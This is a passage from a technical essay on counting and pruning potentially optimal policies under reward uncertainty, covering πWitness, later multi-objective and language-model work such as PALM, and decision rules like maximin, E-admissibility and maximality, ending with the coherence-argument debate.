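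A plan has an expected total reward from each hidden situation. Its value at a belief is the average of these totals, weighted by the belief, so this value is linear in the belief. Plans and situations therefore form a payoff table like the one in the opening section, with situations as the columns.

For example, if three plans have the payoffs of T, M and B, the best achievable value at each belief is the higher of T's and B's, so the planner can delete M.

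Pruning matters because the number of plans grows quickly with their length. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 one-step plans. A longer plan combines a first action with a shorter plan for each observation, which makes 3 × 3² = 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. If only 5 of the 27 two-step plans survive pruning, the planner has 3 × 5² = 75 three-step plans to consider. Pruning is safe here because, whatever the agent believes after its first step, one of the five is at least as good as any deleted plan.

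Regan and Boutilier recognised the same structure in problems with an unknown reward, where a policy's value is linear in the reward function. Their algorithm, πWitness, adapts Witness, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra published in 1998 for agents that cannot directly observe their state.

### A complete run of πWitness

πWitness looks for one-step changes that beat every policy found so far. The earlier example with two situations, equally likely starts and a discount factor of 1/2 is small enough to follow the whole search. Let staying in 1 pay θ, staying in 2 pay 1 − θ, and each move cost 0.4, where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The occupancy frequencies give these values:

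- always stay: 1
- settle in 1: 1.5θ − 0.2
- settle in 2: 1.3 − 1.5θ
- always move: −0.8

The search then runs as follows.

1. At θ = 0.5, "always stay" is optimal, so it goes on the list.
2. The first change to try is moving at the first step if the agent starts in 2, and always staying after that. This is worth 1.5θ − 0.2. A linear program finds that its lead over the list is largest at θ = 1, where it is worth 1.3 against 1. The optimal policy at θ = 1 is "settle in 1", which joins the list.
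3. The opposite change, moving first if the agent starts in 1, leads to θ = 0 and adds "settle in 2".
4. No other one-step change to a listed policy beats the whole list at any θ, so the search ends.

The three listed policies are the potentially optimal ones, and the algorithm never had to evaluate "always move". πWitness does not add the changed policy itself, because a policy that beats an incomplete list might still not be optimal for any reward.

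*A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs* (da Silva and Costa, 2011) corrected an error in the published description. The original formula for a one-step change gives the wrong weights to the possible starting situations. In the example at θ = 1, it values the useful change in step 2 at 0.8 instead of 1.3. It also gives a value of 1.5 to keeping the action in situation 1 as staying, although no policy can earn more than 1.3. A program that used this formula could keep finding the same false improvement forever, so the original experiments presumably used a correct version.

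The number of linear programs is at most the number of survivors times the number of situation-action pairs. With 64 situations, 5 actions and 6,000 survivors, this limit is nearly 2 million. Each program has a constraint for every policy already on the list.

### Counts from 2010 to 2012

Regan and Boutilier described each situation by two to six yes-or-no attributes, which gave between 4 and 64 situations. They generated the transition probabilities at random. The reward was a sum of separate amounts for a few of the attributes, and each amount could lie anywhere in a random interval. They averaged results over 20 problems of each kind.

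In their first experiment, the reward depended on two attributes. The mean number of surviving policies rose slowly with the number of situations, from 3.5 with 4 situations to 7.2 with 16 and 11.3 with 64. The second experiment kept 64 situations and varied the reward:

| Attributes in the reward | Reward dimension | Mean number of survivors | Standard deviation | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
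| 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

The running times reflect the computers and solvers of 2010, but the counts of surviving policies do not depend on hardware. Between the last two rows, the number of survivors grows eightfold. The running time grows nearly seventyfold, because a longer list requires more linear programs and makes each one larger.

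The paper calls the reward in the first experiment two-dimensional, but a reward with two yes-or-no attributes has four unknown amounts, one for each answer. The experiment should therefore be compared with the second row of the table, and the two measurements for 64 situations, 11.3 and 10.2, agree well.

Adding the same number to both unknown amounts for an attribute raises the value of every policy equally, so only the difference between them affects the choice of policy. This halves the number of unknowns that matter. With one attribute, the best policy makes "yes" either as frequent or as rare as possible, so at most two policies can be uniquely optimal. The measured mean of 2.05 is slightly higher, so some runs must have included a policy that only tied for best.

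This distinction also helps reconcile the table with later figures. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, used the same experimental design with a faster algorithm. They divide the space of reward functions into regions, one for each surviving policy. Starting from one region, their algorithm calculates the boundaries, crosses each one and solves for the optimal policy on the other side. Its running time is proportional to the number of surviving policies. The last two columns below show how many policies two partial searches had collected by the time they could estimate minimax regret accurately.

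| Situations | Reward dimension | Survivors | Oh and Kim's search, error below 1% | πWitness, error below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 164 | 62 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 457 | 45 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 842 | 56 |

For 64 situations and a reward dimension of 4, Oh and Kim report about a thousand times as many surviving policies as Regan and Boutilier. Most of the difference disappears if Oh and Kim counted one dimension per attribute. Their counts of 1,252 and 10,697 would then be less than twice Regan and Boutilier's corresponding counts of 760 and 6,116. Oh and Kim do not say how they counted dimensions, and even under this assumption their figure for 16 situations is about four times Regan and Boutilier's.

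When Regan and Boutilier gave every pair of situation and action its own unknown reward, some problems with at most 7 situations had more than 1,000 surviving policies. By comparison, problems with 64 situations and two attributes had about 10 on average.

### Why the reward dimension matters so much

When a policy's value depends on d feature totals, the uniquely optimal policies are corners of a d-dimensional set. In one dimension, the set is a line segment, which has only two corners however many policies there are. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which the agent lands in one of m situations at random and can then collect a point or decline it. The probabilities are chosen so that all 2ᵐ policies have different expected totals. With 10 situations there are 1,024 distinct totals, but only "always collect" and "never collect" are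 corners.

With more dimensions, each trade-off between features can require its own policy. In another of Yang's examples, the agent passes through d stages and chooses at each one whether to collect a unit of that stage's feature. The possible totals are the corners of a d-dimensional cube. If each feature may be good or bad, each of the 2ᵈ combinations is uniquely optimal for some reward. Yang proves that a list containing an optimal policy for every weighting needs at least one policy per corner, even if the policies can randomise.

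A calculation with random payoff tables shows the same pattern. Suppose there are n options and d states, and the payoffs are drawn independently from continuous distributions, so there are no ties. Let M(n, d) be the expected number of options that no single other option beats in every state.

Rank the options by their payoff in the last state. The option in place k loses in that state only to the k − 1 options above it, so it survives if none of them beats it in all the other states. The payoffs in the other states are independent of this ranking, so each of the top k options is equally likely to be unbeaten within that group. The probability that the k-th option survives is therefore M(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up these probabilities gives

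M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n,

with M(n, 1) = 1, because only one option is best in a single state.

| States | Expected survivors among 1,000 options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 76.5 |
| 6 | 270 |
| 8 | 537 |

Adding options has a much smaller effect. With three states, a million options leave an average of 104 survivors, less than four times as many as a thousand options leave.

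Allowing mixtures removes more policies. If the payoffs in two states are uniform between 0 and 1, a standard formula for the convex hull of random points in a square gives about 5.5 of the 7.5 survivors as best for some belief. Unlike the 7.5, the 5.5 depends on the distribution of the payoffs.

The payoffs of real policies are not independent draws. For example, two policies that differ only in one rarely visited situation have nearly equal payoffs in every state. The number of surviving policies also depends on how the states are related. If two value functions rank the policies in the same order, only one policy survives, but if they rank them in opposite orders, no policy beats another under both. The calculation explains why adding states increases the number of survivors more than adding options does, but it cannot predict that number for a particular decision process.

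### What small random problems cannot show

The number of surviving policies varies widely from problem to problem. In three of the four rows of Regan and Boutilier's table, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean. Each row covers 20 problems, so the standard error of the mean of 760 is about 160. A designer's own problem could easily have several times more survivors than the average, or far fewer.

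Experiments on random problems also reveal little about the worst case. With only two reward features, the number of corners in some planning problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Yang derives this from results on shortest paths in networks where the length of each link depends on an adjustable parameter. As the parameter changes, the shortest path can switch extremely often. A random generator would be very unlikely to produce these carefully constructed networks, which also rely on very precise link lengths. By contrast, if each step adds either nothing or one unit of a single feature, a plan of H steps with d features has at most (H + 1)ᵈ possible totals, or 121 for ten steps and two features.

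Designed tasks could also have fewer distinct trade-offs than random problems of the same size. A random transition model gives the agent no doors, tools or irreversible choices. In a real task, a few such choices may determine almost everything the designer cares about.

The sample is also limited to problems that the algorithms could finish. An exact count already took an average of 22 hours for 64 situations and eight unknown amounts, so a problem with millions of survivors would never have appeared in the table. The experiments all assumed a known environment, so they do not show how many policies survive when the environment is uncertain too.

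### Keeping a partial list

When an exact list is too long, the designer can keep part of it and limit the loss. The *value error* ε of a partial list is the largest gap, over all feasible reward functions, between the value of the best possible policy and that of the best listed policy. If the feasible set is convex, an expected-utility maximiser who keeps only the partial list loses at most ε, whatever their belief.

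Regan and Boutilier wanted to compute minimax regret. A policy's regret for a reward function is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that function. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. The best policy for a reward function is always potentially optimal, so an exact list of survivors is enough for the calculation.

With a partial list, the calculation replaces V(r) with a number between V(r) − ε and V(r). It therefore underestimates each policy's worst-case regret, and the minimax regret, by at most ε. Regan and Boutilier also prove that the policy with the lowest estimated worst-case regret has an actual worst-case regret within 2ε of the minimum. The bound can be tightened to ε, because the policy's estimated regret is no higher than the true minimum and its actual regret exceeds the estimate by at most ε.

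A short list of policies often gives only a small error. Regan and Boutilier changed πWitness to work first on the policies that had brought the largest improvements, and tested it on random problems with five actions and three reward attributes. The error in minimax regret fell below 2% of its true value after about 300 policies in problems with 128 situations, and after about 500 in problems with 256. Finding those policies took less than one hour for the smaller problems and less than two for the larger ones. Each regret calculation then took under half a second.

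Oh and Kim's table shows that the order of the search matters. With 64 situations and a reward dimension of 4, πWitness needed 72 policies to bring the error below 5%, while Oh and Kim's partial search collected 730. Their search was still faster, taking 26 seconds to πWitness's 243, and only theirs reached an error below 1% within the 20-minute limit. They suggest finding a better order as future work.

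Da Silva and Costa build the set of achievable feature totals from the inside. Their algorithm, πHull, starts with a few corners, picks a face of the shape they span, and solves for the policy that lies furthest beyond it. They tested πHull on problems with 50 situations, 5 actions and either 5 or 10 reward features. A few policies were enough for a good minimax-regret decision, and a version that examined only some of the faces took at most a quarter as long per policy as their modified πWitness. The difficulty is that each new corner adds about 32 faces with 5 features and about a million with 10.

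### The region-vertex method

πWitness does not report how large the value error still is when a designer stops it early. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solved this problem in 2011 with a method based on Cheng's 1988 algorithm for partially observable problems.

Each listed policy has a region of reward functions for which it is the best on the list. Within that region, the policy's value is linear in the reward, while the best achievable value is convex. The policy's shortfall from the best achievable value is therefore convex too, so it is largest at a corner of the region. The algorithm only has to solve for an optimal policy at each corner, find the corner with the largest shortfall, and add that corner's optimal policy to the list.

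The policies T, B and H from the opening section illustrate this, with the probability p of L in place of the reward. Suppose the list contains only T and B. Their regions meet at p = 0.5, so the corners are 0, 0.5 and 1. There is no shortfall at 0 or 1, but at 0.5 the best listed policy yields 0.5 and H yields 0.7, so the value error is 0.2. Adding H creates new corners at 0.3 and 0.7. The shortfall is zero at both, so the list is complete.

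In 20 random problems with 128 situations, the value error fell to well under 1% of its initial level after 500 policies and close to 0.1% after 2,000. This is a generous standard, because the initial level is the error with no policies on the list, and a single good policy might remove most of it. The method was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage shrank as the reward dimension grew.

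The same paper describes how to update the list while a user answers questions about the reward. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so some listed policies are no longer potentially optimal. For each policy, the program stores one reward function under which that policy was optimal. It keeps the policy if that function is still feasible. Otherwise, it solves a linear program to find another, and removes the policy if there is none. Removing policies makes room for new ones that are useful for the remaining reward functions.

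Regan and Boutilier tried this on a model of a system that uses prompts to guide people with dementia through tasks such as handwashing. The model had 12 unknown reward amounts, including the penalty for a more intrusive prompt. They kept the list short enough to compute minimax regret within a second, so it held less than 5% of the surviving policies. They assumed that the program had ten seconds to update the list while waiting for each answer.

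With a fixed list, the upper bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at roughly 18% of its initial level. The program found the optimal policy after about 60 questions with an updated list. It took about 12 questions to reduce the bound to 20% of its initial level, compared with almost 35 with the fixed list. The questions were simple, such as whether a particular reward was above a given number.

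### Recent work on several objectives

Research on reinforcement learning with several objectives now studies much larger systems, but it rarely counts all the surviving policies. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the *convex coverage set* as the achievable returns that are optimal for some linear combination of the objectives. These are the returns of the potentially optimal policies. One of its measures of success is hypervolume, the volume of the region of returns that the policies found so far dominate, down to a reference point. A single policy that does better on every objective can increase this volume, so hypervolume does not measure how many policies the designer needs.

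*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a count. It calculates the share of possible weightings for which each achieved return is best, then takes the exponential of the shares' entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, to get an effective number of trade-offs. If three returns are each best for a third of the weightings, the effective number is 3. If one is best for 98% of weightings and the other two for 1% each, it is only about 1.1, although all three are potentially optimal. A designer can use the measure to see how varied the typical choices are, but an exact list must still include all three returns.

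The nearest recent equivalent to the older counts is in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026), where a small grid world has 21 distinct policies that are each optimal for some preference. The paper also measures how closely mixtures of a few basis policies can reproduce the occupancy frequencies of policies suited to different preferences. On a simulated hopping robot, selecting 15 basis policies instead of 3 reduced the mean discrepancy from 0.443 to 0.231. The three policies learned by the paper's own training algorithm left a discrepancy of 1.33, so a short list helps only if it contains the right policies.

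For language models, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a short list that is nearly optimal for every weighting of several reward functions. Their algorithm, PALM, works in three stages:

1. It lays a grid over the possible weightings.
2. It trains a policy for a grid point only if the policies it already has might not be good enough there.
3. It removes policies that the others make unnecessary.

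The second stage relies on convexity, which means that the best achievable value at an average of two weightings is at most the average of the best values at each. In the example with T, B and H, suppose the search has found best values of 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1. The best value at p = 0.75 is then at most 0.85. B yields 0.75 there, so it falls short by at most 0.1, and a designer who accepts that loss does not need to train another policy.

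The table shows the largest lists that Kim and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Reward functions | Weightings on the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and helpful answers to maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Better and safer answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer, a set of prompts for assistants | 4 of 19 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

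The HelpSteer experiment used four weakly correlated reward functions, selected from 19. The grid gives each function's weight 16 levels and requires at least one weight to be at the top level before rescaling, which makes 16⁴ − 15⁴ = 14,911 combinations. The same grid over all 19 reward functions would have about 5 × 10²² combinations.

The tolerances used for pruning roughly indicate how much value is lost. In three HelpSteer training runs, PALM reduced the list to two policies by accepting a value up to 18–21% below a reference value at each grid point. The tolerance was 12–19% for three policies, 0–13% for four and 0–10% for five. These percentages depend on where zero lies on the reward scale, because adding a constant to every reward changes the ratio between two values but not their difference. Kim and colleagues also measured the loss on weightings they had not used to build the lists.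 PALM generally did better than lists of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weightings. When they evaluated the HelpSteer lists with all 19 reward functions, the loss increased only moderately. They checked 50 weightings for the four reward functions and 100 for all 19, so the true worst-case loss could be higher.

Evenly spaced weightings can produce policies that behave almost identically. When asked about killing rabbits for fun, a model that weighted "better" and "safer" equally gave almost the same answer as the model trained only for safety. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and the resulting answer differed from those of the models trained on either objective alone.

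These lists of three to six policies are not comparable with the thousands of survivors in the older experiments, because PALM keeps only enough policies to be nearly optimal, whereas πWitness finds every policy that is optimal for some reward. None of these recent papers reports an exact count for a language model, and in some cases the count would be infinite. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the usual penalty, almost every change in the weights changes the optimal policy slightly, so infinitely many policies are each uniquely optimal for some weights. A designer can still ask how many policies are needed to keep the loss below a chosen level, which is the question PALM addresses.

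## Decision makers for whom the deletion is not safe

An expected-utility maximiser never loses anything by deleting a dominated policy. Other decision makers might, for example because they want the best guaranteed result or have no single belief to average with. Whether they can safely delete M depends largely on whether they can really choose a mixture of T and B.

### The best worst case and the smallest regret

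The table adds two columns to the opening example. Regret is a policy's shortfall from the best policy in the same state.

| Option | Pays in L | Pays in R | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between T and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The *maximin* rule picks the option with the highest worst payoff. If the designer must choose a single policy, both maximin and minimax regret pick M. Deleting M would lower the guaranteed payoff from 0.4 to 0 and raise the largest regret from 0.6 to 1.

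If the designer can toss a coin between T and B and judges it by its expected payoff in each state, the coin has a higher worst payoff and a lower maximum regret than M. The same holds for any strictly dominated policy, because the dominating mixture has a higher expected payoff in every state. Its worst payoff is therefore higher, and its regret is lower in every state because the best payoff available there is unchanged. But this designer must actually toss the coin. An expected-utility maximiser can replace M with whichever of T and B looks better, whereas for a maximin designer each of them alone is worse than M.

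Maximin and minimax regret also compare payoffs across states, which dominance does not. If the states are value functions, adding 1 to every payoff in column L does not change how that value function ranks the policies. But T's payoffs are then (1, 1) and M's are (1.4, 0.4), so maximin picks T. Added constants do not affect minimax regret, but multiplying column R by 10 raises M's largest regret to 6 and leaves T's at 1. Whether either rule favours M therefore depends on how the designer has scaled the two value functions.

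Regret also depends on which options are available. If T and M are the only policies, T's largest regret is 0.4 and M's is 0.6, so the rule picks T. Likewise, it picks B if B and M are the only policies. The rule picks M only when T and B are both available, because B raises T's regret in L and T raises B's regret in R. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, finds the same pattern in a similar example, though he thinks the rule deserves further study.

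### Whether a coin toss is a real hedge

Howard Raiffa used the coin in 1961 to criticise a pattern of choice that Daniel Ellsberg had described. Many people would rather bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with known odds than from one that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Raiffa pointed out that if they tossed a coin to choose which colour to bet on, they would win with probability one half whatever the second urn contained.

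There are two ways to calculate what the coin guarantees in the designer's problem:

- *State by state.* The average over heads and tails is 0.5 in L and 0.5 in R, so the coin guarantees 0.5.
- *Toss by toss.* After heads the designer runs T, and after tails B. Each has a worst payoff of 0, so the coin guarantees 0.

M guarantees 0.4 by either calculation. The first treats the coin as landing after the state is settled, and the second as landing before. Under a standard axiom, due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, people are indifferent between the two orders. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* replaces this axiom with a weaker one, on the grounds that a toss made before the state is realised may protect someone only until the coin lands. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) also find the usual order, with the coin last, too restrictive in some cases.

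The case for the coin starts from the fact that the payoffs are utilities. A known fair gamble between 0 and 1 is therefore worth 0.5 by definition, and the designer faces exactly that gamble in each state. Risk itself cannot be someone's reason for preferring M, because the utilities already account for it.

The objection to tossing a coin is that its known odds no longer apply once it lands. After heads, the designer holds T and still doesn't know the odds of L. If switching is possible, maximin now favours M or another toss, and the same happens after every toss. The coin therefore helps only a designer who can commit to its result. To commit, the designer could have the system toss the coin without reporting the outcome, or could delete M in advance. Deleting M harms a maximin designer who cannot mix, but it may help one who can mix and would otherwise be tempted to switch. Even with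 commitment, the people affected get 0 if the coin lands heads and L is true.

The disagreement matters less if the policy runs many times. Suppose a hundred systems all face the same unknown state and their payoffs add up. Running T on fifty and B on the other fifty gives an average payoff of exactly 0.5 in either state, without a coin toss. If each system tossed its own coin, the average would fall below 0.4 less than 2% of the time.

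In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang report laboratory experiments inspired by Raiffa's argument. Some subjects first watched short videos that emphasised particular ways of thinking about the problem. Subjects' choices showed that they did not fully understand the problem, but further clarification made them more inclined to avoid unknown odds. Their reluctance therefore did not come only from misunderstanding, though the experiments cannot show whether it is reasonable.

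### E-admissibility and maximality

A *credal set* is the set of beliefs that a decision maker regards as permissible. Suppose the designer permits every probability p of L from 0 to 1. T is then better than B at some permitted beliefs and worse at others, so the designer need not prefer either. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes two rules for such cases:

- *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi recommends, keeps an option if it is best, possibly tied, for at least one permitted belief.
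- *Maximality*, which Peter Walley champions, keeps an option unless some single alternative is better under every permitted belief.

M fails the first test because, at every belief, either T or B is better by at least 0.1. It passes the second because it beats T when p is above 0.6 and beats B when p is below 0.4. If the credal set contains only one belief, both rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

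Under Levi's rule, a designer can delete any strictly dominated policy whether or not mixing is possible, but under Walley's rule, maximality, the deletion is safe only if the dominating mixture is itself an option. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that the two rules agree if there are only two options or if the decision maker can randomise. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out an exception in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the credal set is not closed, maximality can keep an option that is best for no permitted belief, even when all mixtures are available. The earlier example of P, Q and Z, whose set of situations lacked half an edge, shows how this can happen.

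Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that maximality ignores the size of gains and losses. In his example, one gamble wins $55 in the first state and loses $45 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third option pays nothing. At even odds each gamble is worth $5, and at any other odds one of them is worth more, so the third option is never best. If each gamble instead wins $45 or loses $55, both are worth −$5 at even odds, and the third option is best there. Maximality keeps all three options in both versions because it compares them in pairs, and neither option in any pair is better at every belief. To Levi, choosing an option that is best for no permitted belief is like judging a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

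Walley knew of such examples and thought it reasonable to assume that people can choose any mixture of their options. Levi replies that decision problems in which they can are the exception. If all mixtures were always available, nobody could face a choice between exactly two options.

Bradley defends maximality with a principle he calls union consistency. If someone could reasonably choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, they should be able to choose it when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this principle because M is admissible when the only alternative is T, and when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available.

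Levi accepts this result. The beliefs that favour M over T put p above 0.6, while those that favour M over B put p below 0.4, so M can be permissible against each alone without being permissible when both are available. Nehring's *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) supports the general point that a choice meant to be robust under uncertainty depends on context and can legitimately violate standard consistency conditions.

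Bradley also asks why it should matter that an option would lose to a mixture that is not available. This is a good objection to rejecting M merely because it loses to such a mixture. Levi's rule, however, excludes M because some available policy has a higher expected payoff, whatever the designer believes. By the equivalence theorem, this follows if a mixture beats M, even if nobody can run that mixture.

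Maximality has a drawback that Bradley admits. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads and 1p otherwise. With a fair coin, the first bet is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p. The second is better only if the probability of heads is below about 1% or above about 99.9%, but those cases are enough for maximality to keep it.

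E-admissibility keeps it too, because it is best if heads is impossible. Maximin ranks it above the first bet, because its lowest expected payoff is 1p rather than 0. Minimax regret selects the first bet. Bradley concludes that avoiding dominated options is necessary for rational choice but not sufficient. A decision maker should use maximality to reject options without assuming that all the remaining ones are rational choices.

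*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives each of the two rules its own set of axioms, so neither is just a loose version of the other. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) offers a compromise. The decision maker sets how far an option that passes Walley's test may fall short of Levi's, and a linear program finds the options that qualify.

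### Narrower sets of beliefs

With a payoff of 0.7, M survives if the designer permits every belief. Now suppose that the designer is confident that p lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The expected payoffs at the two ends of this range are:

| Policy | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 |

B is better than M under both beliefs in the table's columns, and so under every belief between them. Both rules therefore delete M, and they also delete T. The designer can run the ordinary dominance test on this table instead of the original because every permitted belief is a weighted average of these two.

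Under both rules, narrowing the credal set never brings back a rejected option, as *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* points out, so earlier deletions stand. Under maximin, which ranks policies by their lowest expected payoff, narrowing the set can make a rejected policy the best choice. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest expected payoff is 0.7 for M and 0 for B, so maximin picks M. If the designer then learns that p is between 0.8 and 0.9, B's lowest expected payoff rises to 0.8 and maximin picks B, which is no longer available if the designer kept only M.

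A deletion based on a narrow range for p may no longer be safe if the designer's estimate moves outside that range. If the designer later decides that p is 0.5, they have to restore M, because its expected payoff is then 0.7 and B's is 0.5.

Levi's treatment of uncertain values can also delete policies that the dominance test keeps. He pairs every permitted belief about the facts with every permitted value function, which excludes beliefs that link the two. The hedge in the earlier table of two value functions and two environments was best only under such links, so it is not E-admissible by his method, though no mixture dominates it. Levi acknowledges that others have challenged this way of combining beliefs with values.

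### When only the ranking of outcomes is known

A designer may know which outcomes are better but not by how much. Any increasing transformation of the payoffs is then equally acceptable, including the square root that made M undominated in the opening section.

In 1993 Tilman Börgers, who also co-wrote *Dominance and Optimality*, introduced a form of dominance for this case. An option is dominated in his sense if, for every non-empty set of states, some other option, which may vary with the set, is at least as good in all of those states and better in at least one. He proved that an option is undominated in this sense exactly when it is best for some belief and some utility function that agrees with the ranking. M is undominated because neither T nor B is at least as good as M in both states.

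Guarino and Ziegler (2021), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Strategic Interactions under Ignorance*, give an example in which the dominating option does have to vary:

| Option | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first option is never worse than the third and is better in the second state. If the second state is impossible, the first and third options tie, but the second option is better than both. The third option is therefore dominated in Börgers's sense. W in the opening section is not dominated in this sense, because it ties for best when L is the only possible state.

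Guarino and Ziegler study players who have no probabilities, only a set of states they consider possible. A pessimistic player picks the option whose worst payoff within that set is highest. In one of their games, the options pay (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) across two states. A pessimist who considers both states possible picks (1, 1). An even mixture of the other two options would pay 1.5 on average in each state, but a player who knows only how the payoffs rank has no reason to compare 1.5 with 1.

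Börgers's test can also keep options that a pessimist would never choose. Suppose three options have payoffs (6, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3) across two states. No single option dominates the middle one, so the test keeps it. But a pessimist who considers only the first state possible picks the first option, and one who considers only the second state or both states possible picks the last. The middle option is still best under some belief for an expected-utility maximiser, however risk-averse, and is ruled out only under maximin itself.

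According to Guarino and Ziegler, theorists have not agreed on what rationality requires of players without probabilities. One proposal rules out any option that another single option weakly dominates across the states the player considers possible. A more lenient one rules out an option only if another single option is strictly better in all those states. M survives under both, so a designer who has only a ranking should keep M and delete options that another single option dominates.

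### Whether avoiding dominated policies requires expected utility

Some writers on AI safety argue that a sufficiently capable agent will maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would follow dominated policies. Older versions of the argument use bets and trades. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for certain, yet looks fair to someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with defective preferences worse off than at the start.

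abramdemski (2018), in *Complete Class*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds these arguments unsatisfying because they rely on hypothetical games that the agent may never play. The complete class theorem instead identifies a better policy in the problem the agent actually faces. In the essay's example, which has the same structure as T, M and B, a friendly adviser could show the agent the better mixture without knowing what the agent believes. Every policy that no mixture improves on is best for some belief.

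The essay also tries to drop some of the theorem's assumptions. It derives the numerical payoffs from the agent's ranking of policies in each state. Mixtures are harder to remove because, as abramdemski says, they are central to the argument. The essay treats coin tosses as part of the world to avoid assuming that the agent already has probabilities for them.

Critics object that the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to prove. An expected-utility maximiser has *complete* preferences, meaning that it prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. The theorem assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences within each state, because without them the table would have no payoffs. It therefore cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences must follow dominated policies.

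Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If we add 0.01 to both of T's payoffs, an agent that was indifferent between T and B would now prefer T. But an agent that permits every belief from 0 to 1 would still have no preference, because B remains better when L is likely enough.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such agents. The agent starts with T and swaps it for B, then swaps B for a version of T that pays 0.01 less in both states. It has no preference against either swap, but it ends up with something worse than it started with. The critics answer that its preferences do not require it to make both swaps. It can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows the trades in advance and can plan ahead, it can follow this rule without acting against a preference.

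Defenders of the coherence argument reply that every theorem has assumptions and that a short description in English always leaves some out. A theorem that assumes completeness can still establish something important about agents that satisfy it. For example, if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can lead it through a cycle of swaps at a loss, its preferences cannot be cyclic. The critics point out that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which results deserve the name "coherence theorem". Both sides agree that an argument for AI risk also needs some other reason to expect AI systems to have goals.

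In the 1980s, philosophers and economists had a related dispute about which assumption of expected utility theory to give up. An *Editors Note* in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* introduces the exchange. Like Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld would give up the assumption that preferences order all options. Edward McClennen would give up independence, the principle that a part two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Peter Hammond opposed weakening any of the theory's assumptions.

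An example from Bradley shows what can go wrong without independence. Someone will roll a fair die and then toss a coin of unknown bias. If the die lands even, the decision maker wins £6 if the coin lands tails. If the die lands odd, the decision maker receives one of two bets. The first pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and the second pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails.

A maximin decision maker who sees an odd roll takes the second bet, which guarantees £2. Before the roll, though, the first bet gives expected winnings of £5 on heads and £3 on tails, while the second gives £1 and £7. The decision maker therefore plans to take the first bet but switches to the second after an odd roll.

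### Acting as if one had a belief

A policy that no mixture dominates is best for some belief, but the agent that chose it may not hold that belief. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, considers people who follow Wald's approach to statistical decisions. Their preferences may conflict with expected utility theory, yet they always choose as if they were maximising expected utility. This is true even if they use Wald's minimax rule, the counterpart of maximin for losses.

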